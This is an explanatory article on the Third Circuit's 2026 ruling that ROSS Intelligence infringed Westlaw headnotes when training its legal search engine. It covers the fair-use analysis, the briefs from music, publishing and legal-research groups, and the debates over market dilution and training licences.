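# Industry and advocacy reactions to the Third Circuit's decision in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence

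## The dispute and what the Third Circuit decided

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* is a US copyright case about how a startup, ROSS Intelligence, trained its legal search engine. ROSS made its training data partly from the text of Westlaw, a legal research service owned by the publisher Thomson Reuters. On 29 September 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that ROSS had infringed Thomson Reuters's copyright and rejected its defence of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, described it as the first AI-training copyright case that a US appeals court has decided, which is why people with no stake in legal research have argued about it since.

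ROSS had already shut its platform in 2021 and, according to Brinsa, cited the cost of the lawsuit. Three computer science students at the University of Toronto had founded the company after entering a competition for teams using IBM's Watson computer. They wanted lawyers to be able to type a question in plain English instead of stringing keywords together.

### What a headnote is

A headnote is a publisher's short summary of one point of law in a court opinion. Opinions can run to dozens of pages, and a lawyer may need only one paragraph. On Westlaw, headnotes appear above the opinion, and each links to the matching passage. Thomson Reuters also files its headnotes in the Key Number System, an index of legal topics that researchers use to find other opinions on the same point.

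In the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) described the guidelines that Westlaw's editors follow. They keep a headnote to 800 characters where they can and include only the essential facts. Accuracy comes first, so they generally stay with the court's own language. But each headnote must also make sense to someone who does not have the opinion in front of them, so editors must add context and recast sentences. Much of the later dispute over the ruling is about how much freedom editors have in meeting both requirements.

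The headnotes at issue, and the questions ROSS's contractor made from them, are under seal, so Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) invented an example for his trial court opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. He started with a sentence in which the Supreme Court defines the word "original", with an aside about copying from other works. His imaginary headnote drops the aside and tightens the rest. His imaginary training question puts "Does" at the front of the headnote, adjusts the verb and changes almost nothing else. The question is much closer to the headnote than to the Supreme Court's sentence, and Bibas looked for the same difference in the real material.

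### How ROSS trained its search engine

ROSS already had about ten million judicial opinions, which are in the public domain. To train its search engine, it still needed examples of questions paired with passages that did or did not answer them. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor.

ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote roughly 25,000 training memos (the trial court called them "Bulk Memos"). Each memo had one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The drafters, some of whom worked for a subcontractor, Morae Global, used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. LegalEase's guide showed them how to build a question from a headnote but told them not to simply copy and paste. Knowing Machines' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* adds that the project used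 a bot to scrape text from Westlaw.

The drafters graded each passage "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if it mostly did, "topical" if it was somewhat responsive, and "irrelevant" if it did not respond at all. Every memo had to contain at least one of each. Montgomery-Reeves noted that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote behind the question. So the headnote supplied the question's wording, and Westlaw's link often pointed the drafter to the best answer.

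ROSS converted the memos into a machine-readable format and fed them to its program, which picked up patterns in how passages relate to questions. Its lawyer told the trial court that ROSS used 80% of the memos for initial training and the other 20% for validation, a check on what the program had learned.

ROSS's customers never saw a headnote. *Headnote Wars in the AI Space* (Crouch, 2025) described an engine that took questions in plain language and returned ranked, cited passages from judicial opinions. It wrote no text of its own. ROSS relied most on this fact, since all of the copying happened inside the company, to build a product whose output infringed nobody's copyright.

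### The copyright rules in play

US copyright protects only original works. In *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a dispute over a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that the author must have created the work independently and with some creativity, though an extremely small amount is enough. The effort a publisher puts into a work does not count. A collection of facts can qualify if the compiler was at least slightly creative in choosing and arranging them. The Court held in 1888 that judicial opinions cannot be copyrighted.

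The merger doctrine also limits copyright, which protects an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, protecting the words would effectively give the author a monopoly on the idea, so courts refuse to protect them. For headnotes, the dispute is over how many short, accurate ways there are to state a given point of law.

A defendant who has copied protected expression can still plead fair use, and has to prove it. Congress listed four factors for judges to weigh:

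1. The purpose and character of the use. Courts ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that its purpose or character differs from that of the original work.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets more protection than a factual compilation.
3. How much of the work the defendant used, and how important that portion was.
4. The effect on the market for the work or on its value. The central worry is market substitution, where a new product replaces the original or a licence for it.

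Courts give the most weight to the first and fourth factors. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court said the first factor will probably count against the copier if the new use is commercial and its purpose is the same as the original's or highly similar, unless the copier has some other justification. That test is a large part of why ROSS lost.

### Two rulings from the same trial judge

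Thomson Reuters sued in Delaware in 2020. The case went to Bibas, a Third Circuit judge sitting as a trial judge by special assignment. On 25 September 2023 he largely denied Thomson Reuters summary judgment, which a court grants without trial when no reasonable jury could find otherwise. He thought then that the headnotes' originality depended on how much their text overlapped with the opinions, and that a jury should decide this. He also left fair use to the jury, because ROSS might have created a new kind of research platform with a different purpose from Westlaw's.

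While preparing for a trial set for August 2024, he went through the materials more closely and changed his mind. He postponed the trial and invited both sides to file new motions. On 11 February 2025, in an opinion that opens with the remark that "a wise man knows when he is wrong", he ruled for Thomson Reuters on most of what it asked for.

An analogy with sculpture persuaded Bibas that headnotes could be original. Nobody can hold copyright in a raw block of marble, but a sculptor who chooses what to cut away creates a work that copyright protects. Bibas reasoned that an editor does the same thing by picking the few words that matter out of a long opinion, even if all of them are the judge's. This reasoning would let a publisher claim copyright in a judge's sentence because it chose that sentence. Bibas accepted that consequence in principle but granted no judgment on any verbatim headnote,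 because when a headnote and an opinion use identical words, nobody can tell from a matching question in a training memo which one the drafter copied.

Thomson Reuters accused ROSS of infringing 21,787 headnotes and sought summary judgment on two batches, one of 5,367 and one of 2,830. These numbers recur in discussion of the case. Bibas had ordered ROSS to list the headnotes that quoted opinions verbatim or nearly so. ROSS left the 5,367 off its list, and Thomson Reuters argued that by doing so ROSS had admitted they were protectable. Bibas replied that the omission might concede something about how the headnotes compared with the opinions, but nothing about whether the memos had copied the headnotes, so he left that batch for trial.

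The evidence for the smaller batch of 2,830 headnotes was much stronger because it came from ROSS's side. ROSS's own expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, had reported that these memo questions closely resembled the headnotes, and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. Bibas treated this as a concession of copying, but still compared each question, headnote and opinion himself. He found infringement for 2,243 headnotes, or about 79%, whose language closely matched the memo question but not the opinion. He thought the match was so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the other 587 for a jury.

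His method shaped which headnotes were at issue on appeal. In these 2,243 headnotes, the editor's wording visibly departs from the judge's, so they are the most favourable examples for Thomson Reuters in the record. They make up about a tenth of what it had accused ROSS of copying. The list is under seal, so most outsiders who argue about whether these headnotes deserve protection do not know which ones they are.

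### The appeal and the sealed opinion

Appeals normally wait until a case is over, but at both sides' request, Bibas certified two questions for early appeal: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original as a matter of law, and whether ROSS's use of the headnotes was fair. ROSS worded the questions more pointedly. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, it asked whether "a short quote or paraphrase of a judicial holding" is copyrightable, and whether fair use protects an internal use of headnotes that led only to non-infringing outputs.

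For the purposes of the appeal, ROSS also did not dispute that LegalEase and Morae Global had copied headnotes or that it was responsible for their actions, so the panel could concentrate on the law.

According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model*, Thomson Reuters argued that ROSS could have built its product from the opinions it already held without using Westlaw. Thomson Reuters also said that ROSS had the same purpose as it did, helping researchers find relevant law, and accused ROSS of bad faith for getting the content through LegalEase after being refused a licence.

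The judges heard argument on 11 June 2026. ROSS's lawyer opened by citing *ASTM v. UpCodes*, a fair-use decision the same court had issued that April, and warning that Bibas's ruling "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution" (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). Ritti and Whitford (2026) reported in *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* that the judges spent much of the hearing on whether ROSS had built a market substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative.

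The court filed its opinion under seal on Tuesday 29 September and released it the next day, Brinsa reports. The earliest coverage therefore gave the result without the reasons. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* reported that Thomson Reuters's victory stood, and a follow-up, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, reported how the court described the dispute. Any statement that an organisation issued on the 29th is a response to the outcome rather than to the court's reasoning.

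### How the panel reasoned

Montgomery-Reeves began by rejecting ROSS's presentation of the appeal as a case about the future of legal AI. She wrote that "in truth, this is no more than an ordinary copyright case". New technology often comes up in copyright disputes, and in her view the court's job was to apply the usual principles to it. The court resolved the appeal by concluding that Thomson Reuters's materials had the creative spark that copyright requires, and that ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose while aspiring to compete directly with Westlaw.

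**Originality.** ROSS argued that the headnotes were too close to the underlying opinions to be original. The panel disagreed, pointing to the choices an editor makes. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), an editor had to decide which legal issue a headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point accurately and briefly. Each headnote needed "enough factual background and reasoning to stand on its own". The panel found that these decisions met *Feist*'s requirement of minimal creativity. This argument is easier to accept than the block of marble analogy because it credits the editor with composing the headnote as well as selecting its content. It also fits the 2,243 headnotes well, which Bibas had picked because they differed from the text of the opinions.

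Bibas rejected ROSS's merger defence in a couple of sentences, reasoning that a point of law from a judicial opinion can be expressed in many ways, so idea and expression do not merge. The Third Circuit affirmed his order, and ROSS lost this defence along with its other arguments. ROSS's position had some merit, because Westlaw's own guidelines tell editors to keep close to the court's language, and a headnote that strays far from the holding is a bad headnote. But the editors of these 2,243 headnotes had found words that were not the judge's, so at least two versions of each point existed. Whether two versions imply "many" is less clear, since merger also applies to ideas that can be expressed in only a few ways.

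**Purpose and character (factor one).** ROSS admitted that its use was commercial. Its best argument was about intermediate copying, where a company copies a work during development but leaves it out of the final product. Courts had excused this in *Sega v. Accolade* (1992) and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), where companies copied game software to make compatible products. Bibas relied on those cases in 2023 when he sent the issue to a jury. By 2025 he thought they did not apply, because they concerned computer code, which is mostly functional, and because the copying in them was necessary to reach the unprotected ideas inside the program. ROSS did not need to copy, since it could read the opinions directly and could have paid LegalEase to write questions from scratch.

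The panel was slightly more favorable to ROSS on this factor than Bibas, who had found the use not transformative. Montgomery-Reeves wrote that using the headnotes to train an AI program "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use", as quoted by TechSpot. But ROSS trained the program to benefit its own legal-research platform, and the court called the use "minimally transformative at best".

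Much depends here on how one describes the purpose of ROSS's use. The panel saw it as helping lawyers find the law, which is also the purpose of a headnote, and treated training as one step toward a rival service. Teaching a program to match questions with passages, the other possible description, is not what a headnote is for. Brinsa's summary, that the court "cared what the model was for", seems right.

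Bibas had found that the second and third factors, the nature of the work and the amount used, favored ROSS. He found that headnotes are original but take less creativity than a novel or a painting, so the second factor leaned towards fair use. The third favored ROSS because its users saw only judicial opinions, so none of the copied work reached the public as a possible substitute. He rejected ROSS's argument that it had taken only a small percentage of Westlaw's headnotes. The Supreme Court once held that 300 words from President Ford's memoirs were too many, because they were the heart of the book. The first and fourth factors favored Thomson Reuters and weigh more than the other two, and the Third Circuit upheld the outcome. An appeals court can affirm an order without adopting all of its reasoning, so Bibas's findings for ROSS on these two factors carry less authority than what the panel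 itself wrote about purpose and competition.

**Effect on the market (factor four).** The record was bad for ROSS. Montgomery-Reeves recounted that ROSS compared its platform with Westlaw in advertisements and charged prices "in line with" Westlaw's. ROSS's executives hoped customers would use the platform as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Few other defendants in AI cases will have left such clear evidence that they wanted the copyright owner's customers.

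Bibas had also identified a second market, for data to train legal AI systems. He thought harm to a potential market was enough, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever used its headnotes that way. ROSS, he found, had failed to prove that such a market did not exist or would not be harmed. In 2025 he still treated it as disputed whether Thomson Reuters used the headnotes to improve its own search tool, but Montgomery-Reeves stated as fact that the company had used them to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw. ROSS had also cited the public's interest in access to the law. Bibas answered that the opinions are free to everyone, but that the public has no right to "Thomson Reuters's parsing of the law".

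Some reports treated the market point as the whole decision. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, presented the ruling as a general rule that AI training is not fair use once a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. The court stated its holding much more narrowly, referring to one company's materials and a would-be direct competitor that used them for a highly similar purpose.

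**Generative AI.** Montgomery-Reeves noted that "ROSS's AI was not a generative AI", meaning that it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Bibas had likewise noted that only non-generative AI was before him. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the panel "went out of its way" to make the distinction, although copyright lawyers expected other litigants to test the reasoning almost immediately in pending suits over generative systems.

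### What the ruling leaves open

The Third Circuit did not address the Key Number System. The first certified question included the system, but ROSS forfeited the issue by never challenging the system's originality in its briefs. Bibas's finding that the system is original therefore stands, though he left for trial whether and how ROSS used it.

Most of the headnotes are still in dispute too. A jury would have to decide the claims over the 587 that Bibas left undecided in the smaller batch, the 5,367 in the larger one, and the thousands on which Thomson Reuters did not seek summary judgment. Its claim over editorial decisions in 500 judicial opinions is also unresolved. Even the 2,243 are not quite settled, because some of their copyrights may have expired. ROSS's expert originally put 3,384 headnotes in the smaller batch, and the parties disagree about whether valid registrations still cover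 554 of those.

Neither court has decided what ROSS owes. Thomson Reuters can treat Westlaw's headnotes as one compilation or sue over individual headnotes as separate works. If it sues over individual headnotes, it will need to show which of them were under valid copyright. The choice could greatly change the amount if Thomson Reuters seeks statutory damages, which do not require proof of actual loss. The Copyright Act sets a range for these damages per work and counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that ROSS has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the appeal, so a jury may not consider damages soon.

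## Why the music industry and other copyright owners backed Thomson Reuters

Most of the organisations that backed Thomson Reuters do not publish legal research material. Thomson Reuters' supporters filed twelve amicus briefs in November 2025, after ROSS's supporters had filed ten. An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to a case but wants to inform the court. LawNext's *Film Studios, News Media and Even Competitor LexisNexis* (2025) lists Disney, a trade group for newspapers and magazines, and an association of plumbing officials among Thomson Reuters' supporters. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record labels, and the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), which represents companies that control song rights, filed a joint brief on 25 November.

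### Why record labels cared about headnotes

Record labels are suing companies whose AI turns a short text prompt into a finished song. Copyright does not protect a style or genre, so a generated country ballad that borrows no particular melody, lyric or recording may not infringe any copyright, however much it sounds like the songs used to train the model. The labels' safer claim is that the companies infringed by copying recordings for training.

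ROSS's customers saw only court opinions, which anyone may copy, so Thomson Reuters could win only if copying for training can infringe even when the output doesn't. A ruling for ROSS on that ground would have given AI music companies a defence. This is probably the best explanation of why two music lobbies wrote to the court in a case about legal summaries.

They called the distinction between inputs and outputs legally irrelevant, according to LawNext. Fifteen copyright professors made the same point with more legal support in their own brief, arguing that the right to control reproduction exists whether or not the copier distributes anything. The Copyright Alliance, an umbrella group for copyright owners that had filed its own brief, says in *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case* that the professors relied on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*. In that case, the oil company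 copied journal articles for its own scientists and lost on fair use, even though the scientists wanted the facts in the articles and nobody sold the copies.

The RIAA and NMPA told the court that training an AI model on copyrighted works to create a competing product or service "cannot qualify as fair use", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). This is close to a flat rule, though it applies only when the copier is trying to compete. It goes a good deal further than the position of the professors on the same side, who stressed that courts decide case by case.

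The music groups relied on *Warhol*, the 2023 Supreme Court decision on commercial uses that share the original's purpose. The Copyright Alliance reports that they said *Warhol* "resets the table" because it ties the purpose of a use to whether the use substitutes for the original. On this reading, a company that copies a work to replace it loses on the first fair-use factor and is likely to lose on the fourth. The groups also thought the kind of work didn't matter. MLex's *Music associations back Thomson Reuters' win in US copyright case* (2025) quotes them as saying that a product which "achieves the same objectives as the copyrighted work" is not transformative, whether its users are lawyers looking for cases or people listening to music.

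### Cassettes, file sharing and Suno

The groups wrote that earlier threats, from home taping to peer-to-peer file sharing, are "dwarfed in scope and jeopardy" by AI services. The RIAA and several allies had already likened AI companies to Napster in August 2024, when they backed music publishers against the AI company Anthropic, according to TorrentFreak's *RIAA Backs AI Copyright Lawsuit Against Anthropic, Sees Similarities with Napster*. Napster, a file-sharing service, lost to the labels in court in 2001.

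Universal Music Group and Sony Music are suing Suno, an AI music company, in federal court in Massachusetts. In its answer, Suno said it had trained its models on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" that it could reach on the open internet. ROSS, by comparison, used thousands of headnotes from one publisher. Suno's statement more or less settles whether it copied and how much, but not whether the copying was fair, which is the question the music groups wanted the Third Circuit to help answer.

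The comparison with file sharing is weaker on the law than on scale. A song downloaded from Napster was both the infringing copy and the replacement for a sale, whereas with a music generator the copy is in the training data and the replacement is a new song. The groups recognized this difference. In passages quoted in MediaPost's *Entertainment Industry, Publishers, Others Side Against AI Company In Copyright Battle*, they contrasted the "exact digital copies" of the file-sharing years with AI files that "emulate and compete with human-authored music". They therefore needed another argument to show that competition from new songs was a copyright harm.

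### Market dilution and the Deezer figures

The groups argued that AI output can lower the value of human works by flooding the market, even if it copies none of them, a theory known as market dilution. They wrote that AI has "a unique capacity to output an endless stream of content" and that this content displaces the works the AI trained on. They described AI tracks crowding streaming services, fictional bands collecting royalties, and listeners who cannot tell what they are hearing.

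In the simplest version, a streaming service puts part of its revenue into a pool and divides the pool by share of plays. If the pool is €1 million for a month and AI tracks get 2% of the plays, €20,000 goes to whoever uploaded those tracks and everyone else shares €980,000. No particular musician can show which song reduced their income, so ordinary substitution is hard to prove here.

As evidence of a flood of AI music, the RIAA and NMPA cited Deezer, a French streaming service that detects and labels such tracks. Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving "over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks every day", more than 34% of what labels and distributors delivered to it. By July 2026 the figure was nearly 90,000 a day, Music Business Worldwide reports, and Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer*, wrote that AI tracks had passed half of daily uploads for the first time.

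But these are counts of uploads, and a track that nobody plays takes nothing from the pool. According to the July headline for Belfiore's article on social media, the uploads were not weighing on streams. AI music accounts for only 1 to 3% of listening on Deezer, according to 송 (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. On the simple model above, AI tracks could be taking at most about that share from everyone else. That is a real loss, but far smaller than "half of all uploads" suggests.

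The listening figure may be higher on services that recommend AI music. Deezer had kept more than 42 million AI tracks out of its recommendations by October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content Deezer* (Wendel, 2026). Some evidence also supports the claim that listeners are being fooled. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of people did have some.

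The music groups face a harder problem in showing that unlicensed training caused the harm. A generator trained entirely on licensed songs could produce just as many tracks and take the same share of the royalty pool. The groups' best reply is that a copyright owner who can refuse a licence can also prevent the generator from being built, or at least get paid for it. Their dilution argument then depends heavily on the separate claim that developers ought to buy licences.

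The RIAA, the NMPA and six other music bodies argued against fair use again on 30 March 2026 in RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in the suit over Anthropic's use of song lyrics. Complete Music Update's *Music industry trade bodies join forces with music publishers* (2026) presents market dilution as the core of their argument. The law professors Rebecca Tushnet and Edward Lee replied in that case that the publishers were trying to "radically expand their copyrights", as Complete Music Update (2026) reported in April. They argue that if any new song in a genre counts as harm to the older ones, copyright owners in effect own the genre. This is a serious objection, because copyright has always left musicians free to write new songs in the style of older ones. The music groups would reply that AI is different because no human musician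 writes 90,000 songs a day.

### What ROSS's case could and couldn't support

Market dilution had almost nothing to do with ROSS, whose tool wrote no text of its own that could flood a market. The panel found the more familiar harm of customers leaving one product for a rival. The case could therefore help the music groups with their argument about copying works for training, but it could not test their claim that an endless stream of new songs would dilute the market.

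The analogy between ROSS and music generators such as Suno is stronger than it first looks when it comes to the purpose of the copying. Suno learned from songs to make songs, while ROSS learned from headnotes to return court opinions, so Suno's product is closer to its training material than ROSS's was. However, a music generator produces new expression, which ROSS did not, and courts often count that in favour of fair use.

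Thomson Reuters made this distinction itself in its appeal brief of 19 November 2025. "This is not a generative AI case", its lawyers wrote, according to *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying* (Hughes, 2025), an article in one of the company's own legal newsletters. They asked the judges not to rule on every way an AI company might use copyrighted material. "There may be factual circumstances where such copying is a fair use", they added, but they argued that copying to create a commercial substitute was not one of them.

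They also gave reasons why other AI companies might do better than ROSS. Those companies may be able to argue that their systems benefit the public with new creations. Many also scrape huge amounts of data from the internet, so one owner's work may be a small part of the total, whereas Thomson Reuters said there was no evidence that ROSS had trained on anything except infringing material. Suno could try both arguments against the labels, but the second would be harder to make because the labels own a large part of the recorded music that Suno says it collected.

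Thomson Reuters gave up little with this concession. It needed to beat one failed competitor, and a narrow argument was the easiest way to do that. It also trains its own AI, so it may not have wanted a rule against nearly all unlicensed training. The RIAA and NMPA wanted a precedent for other lawsuits, and they asked for a broader principle than Thomson Reuters did.

### The market for training licences

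Book publishers, news publishers and film studios emphasised licences more than dilution. If developers already pay for training data, one who takes it without paying deprives the owner of a fee. The Association of American Publishers listed more than 40 announced deals between publishers and AI companies. It valued the market at $6 billion, with a projection of $52.4 billion by 2035. The News/Media Alliance, which represents over 2,200 news and magazine publishers, cited more than 100 agreements. The RIAA and NMPA cited deals in the music business.

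News publishers also worried about retrieval-augmented generation, in which an AI system looks up current web pages to answer a question. Someone who gets the day's news that way has less reason to visit the newspaper's site. The Alliance feared that a win for ROSS would let developers build competing news products from its members' reporting and claim fair use. This example is closer to ROSS's conduct than the music example, because the AI product and the newspaper would give the same reader the same information.

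The licensing argument can be circular, because a developer owes a fee for training only if training without permission is unlawful, which is what the court has to decide. Companies may also sign deals to avoid being sued, or to get clean archives and fast access, without believing that the law requires a licence. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, had a decent answer on these facts, which was that ROSS had asked for a licence to Westlaw's content and so evidently thought the material was worth paying for.

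Yet Thomson Reuters had refused ROSS a license, so it had chosen not to collect the fee it lost. According to MLex's summary, the film studios responded that owners have a right to license or not license, and that an owner's refusal does not turn unlicensed copying into fair use. That seems to describe correctly what owners are normally entitled to do, but it shifts the argument from payment to control over who gets to build a rival.

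Writers' guilds and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the AI Coalition for Data Integrity's brief. The coalition claimed substitution, lost licences and dilution. It also urged the Third Circuit not to follow two 2025 trial court rulings, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which it said treated AI training as transformative by default. It still relied on *Kadrey* for its dilution argument, because the judge in that case had accepted that dilution could defeat fair use if the evidence was strong enough.

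### LexisNexis sides with its rival

RELX, the parent company of LexisNexis, filed a brief supporting Thomson Reuters, even though LexisNexis is Westlaw's main competitor. LexisNexis also employs lawyers to write headnotes and has registered copyright in them, so a ruling that headnotes are unprotectable would have put its own copyrights at risk.

LexisNexis's most useful evidence was that it and Thomson Reuters often write different headnotes for the same opinion. This bears on ROSS's claim that there are only a few ways to state a point of law. LexisNexis also used it to answer the charge that copyright gives Thomson Reuters a monopoly in the law. It told the court that the two companies are "ardent competitors" and that each manages without copying the other.

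That answer is only partly convincing. Two large publishers with long-established editorial staffs can each afford to write headnotes, but that is little evidence of what a startup can afford. Both also benefit if a newcomer has to pay for its own training material before it can compete with them. Still, the point about wording doesn't depend on LexisNexis's motives, and anyone with access to both services can check it.

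LexisNexis also predicted that if ROSS won, publishers would have less reason to pay editors, and that small firms and people without lawyers would suffer most as a result. According to MLex's *LexisNexis backs Thomson Reuters in US copyright case over headnotes* (2025), LexisNexis warned against "privileging copyists over creators" and letting "uncurated AI outputs" flood the market. The warning about incentives fits the case well enough, but the one about AI outputs fits it badly, for the same reason that the dilution argument does.

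### What copyright owners said after the ruling

All of these arguments predate the decision of 29 September 2026. The RIAA's and NMPA's position comes from the brief they filed ten months earlier. Music Business Worldwide named both groups in its headline when it covered the ruling on 30 September, and it quoted that brief. Thomson Reuters's position, as described here, comes from what its lawyers told the court in November 2025. On the copyright owners' side, the Copyright Alliance responded to the decision itself on 8 October, when Madigan (2026) argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that it reaches well beyond legal research.

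The Third Circuit's decision binds federal trial courts only in its own circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. The suit against Suno is in Massachusetts and the one over Anthropic's use of lyrics is in California, so the music companies will have to persuade judges who are free to disagree with the decision.

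## The Copyright Alliance's argument that generative AI defendants should worry

Nine days after the ROSS decision, the Copyright Alliance published Madigan's article arguing that the panel's fair use analysis should worry generative AI defendants.

Madigan rightly focuses on the fair use part of the opinion. The holding that headnotes can be copyrighted does little for novelists, because a company accused of copying a novel is unlikely to succeed by arguing that the novel isn't creative enough for copyright. Novelists would gain more from the court's reasons for rejecting ROSS's fair use defence, provided those reasons also apply to systems that generate text.

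He had made a version of this argument earlier in a paper for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. The Alliance developed it in two amicus briefs, one in ROSS's appeal and one in litigation against OpenAI. Only the OpenAI brief came after the panel ruled, so any ruling against ROSS discussed in the older documents is Bibas's 2025 opinion. Their claims need checking against what the appeal judges wrote.

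### What the Alliance asked the Third Circuit to hold

The Alliance is a nonprofit that says it represents the copyright interests of over two million individual creators and more than 15,000 organisations. They include songwriters, photographers, journalists and software developers, and corporations that invest in their work. In its brief of 26 November 2025, the Copyright Alliance (2025) asked the judges to uphold Bibas's rulings that the headnotes are copyrightable and that ROSS's copying was not fair use.

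Most of the brief is about copyrightability. Many of the Alliance's members create works from material that nobody owns, as when an anthologist selects old poems or a journalist selects facts. The Alliance feared that if choosing and condensing a judge's words earned no copyright, courts might discount those choices as well. It conceded that some headnotes quote opinions directly but said that many do not, and pointed to the 2,243 that Bibas had examined. It also argued that even a headnote that quotes an opinion helps to emphasise and organise it.

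The Alliance relied heavily on *West v. Mead Data Central* (1986), in which a federal appeals court sided with West against the company that then owned LexisNexis. The Alliance overstated the case a little by presenting it as explicit protection for West's headnotes. The dispute was about page numbers, and in the passage the Alliance quoted, the court treated the preparation of headnotes as part of how West arranges its collection of cases. The passage is good support for copyright in the collection, but weaker support for copyright in the wording of a single headnote.

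The Alliance spent about eight pages on fair use, most of them on three cases that ROSS's side had cited: *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), about searching scanned books; *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), about thumbnail pictures in an image search engine; and *Google v. Oracle* (2021), about reusing software code in Android phones. Google and Arriba Soft had won on the disputed copying, and the Alliance argued that ROSS's conduct was nothing like theirs.

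The Alliance also told the court that uses like ROSS's are "freely negotiable and licensable, including in AI contexts". This is an odd description of a dispute in which Thomson Reuters had refused to sell ROSS a licence. It fits the wider trade in training data much better, which is what most of the Alliance's members care about.

### Where the argument comes from

When Madigan wrote his Hudson paper, *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement*, copyright owners had brought just over forty suits against AI companies. By June 2026 there were over 100, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* by Kupferschmid (2026), the Alliance's chief executive. He wrote that fair use was an issue in most of them.

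The Hudson paper mainly attacks the precedents that AI companies cite. The most important is *Authors Guild v. Google* (the Google Books case). Google had scanned millions of books without permission so that people could search them and see short snippets. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, allowed this. As Madigan reads the decision, the court did so because the search engine provided information about the books without replacing them, and because there was no market for licences to build such a database. He thinks generative AI fails on both points because it uses whole works to help people make more works of the same kind, and because developers can now buy licences.

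He read a related case, *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), in much the same way. In that case, a digital library gave readers with print disabilities the full text of books. The Second Circuit thought the library's purpose was the same as the authors' but still found fair use, partly because publishers did not usually sell books in specialised formats for the blind.

ROSS's defeat helps Madigan here because it suggests that a company can build a search tool and still lose. ROSS's product looked much more like Google Books than a chatbot does, since it returned passages someone else had already written. An important difference is that Google's snippets pointed readers towards the books it had copied, whereas ROSS's results gave lawyers a way to do without Westlaw.

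In the Hudson paper, Madigan acknowledged that ROSS's technology differed from the models in most other suits. He wrote that "without a generative component" the trial court had easily found the use not transformative, which implies that a generative component might have made the question harder. He still expected other courts to look to the case because of what Bibas had said about markets.

The Alliance was more cautious while the appeal was pending. In its round-up of the briefs supporting Thomson Reuters, it wrote that the issues could have a wide-ranging impact, but also that any decision "should not overly influence other AI infringement cases". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz had likewise described Bibas's ruling as a favourable precedent for copyright owners "but limited to its facts". In October 2026, after the win in the appeals court, the Alliance ran a headline about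 defendants who should worry. Its position probably changed because it now knew which side the case would help. That is no reason to think the later position is wrong, but the earlier warning is still fair.

### Purpose and transformative use

The judges found ROSS's use minimally transformative at best by considering the purpose of the finished product instead of the training. Other supporters of Thomson Reuters had urged this approach. According to the Copyright Alliance, the film studios argued that *Warhol* requires a court to consider the ultimate purpose of a use instead of the immediate act of copying.

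A judge who took the same approach to a generative model would consider the purpose of its output. Madigan argues that the output serves the same purpose as the works the developer copied, so training is unlikely to be transformative. The panel's approach supports looking at the finished product, but Madigan adds the claim that the product shares its training material's purpose, and how true that is depends on the product.

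Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on millions of texts, including a thriller. One user asks the chatbot for a thriller to read on a plane, and another asks why her spreadsheet shows an error. Only the first user wants what the novelist sells, although the model that answers both was trained on the same copy of the novel. ROSS sold one service with one purpose, so the panel did not have to decide how to describe a product with thousands of purposes. Madigan's description fits a music generator such as Suno, which is trained on songs and produces songs, far better than it fits a general chatbot.

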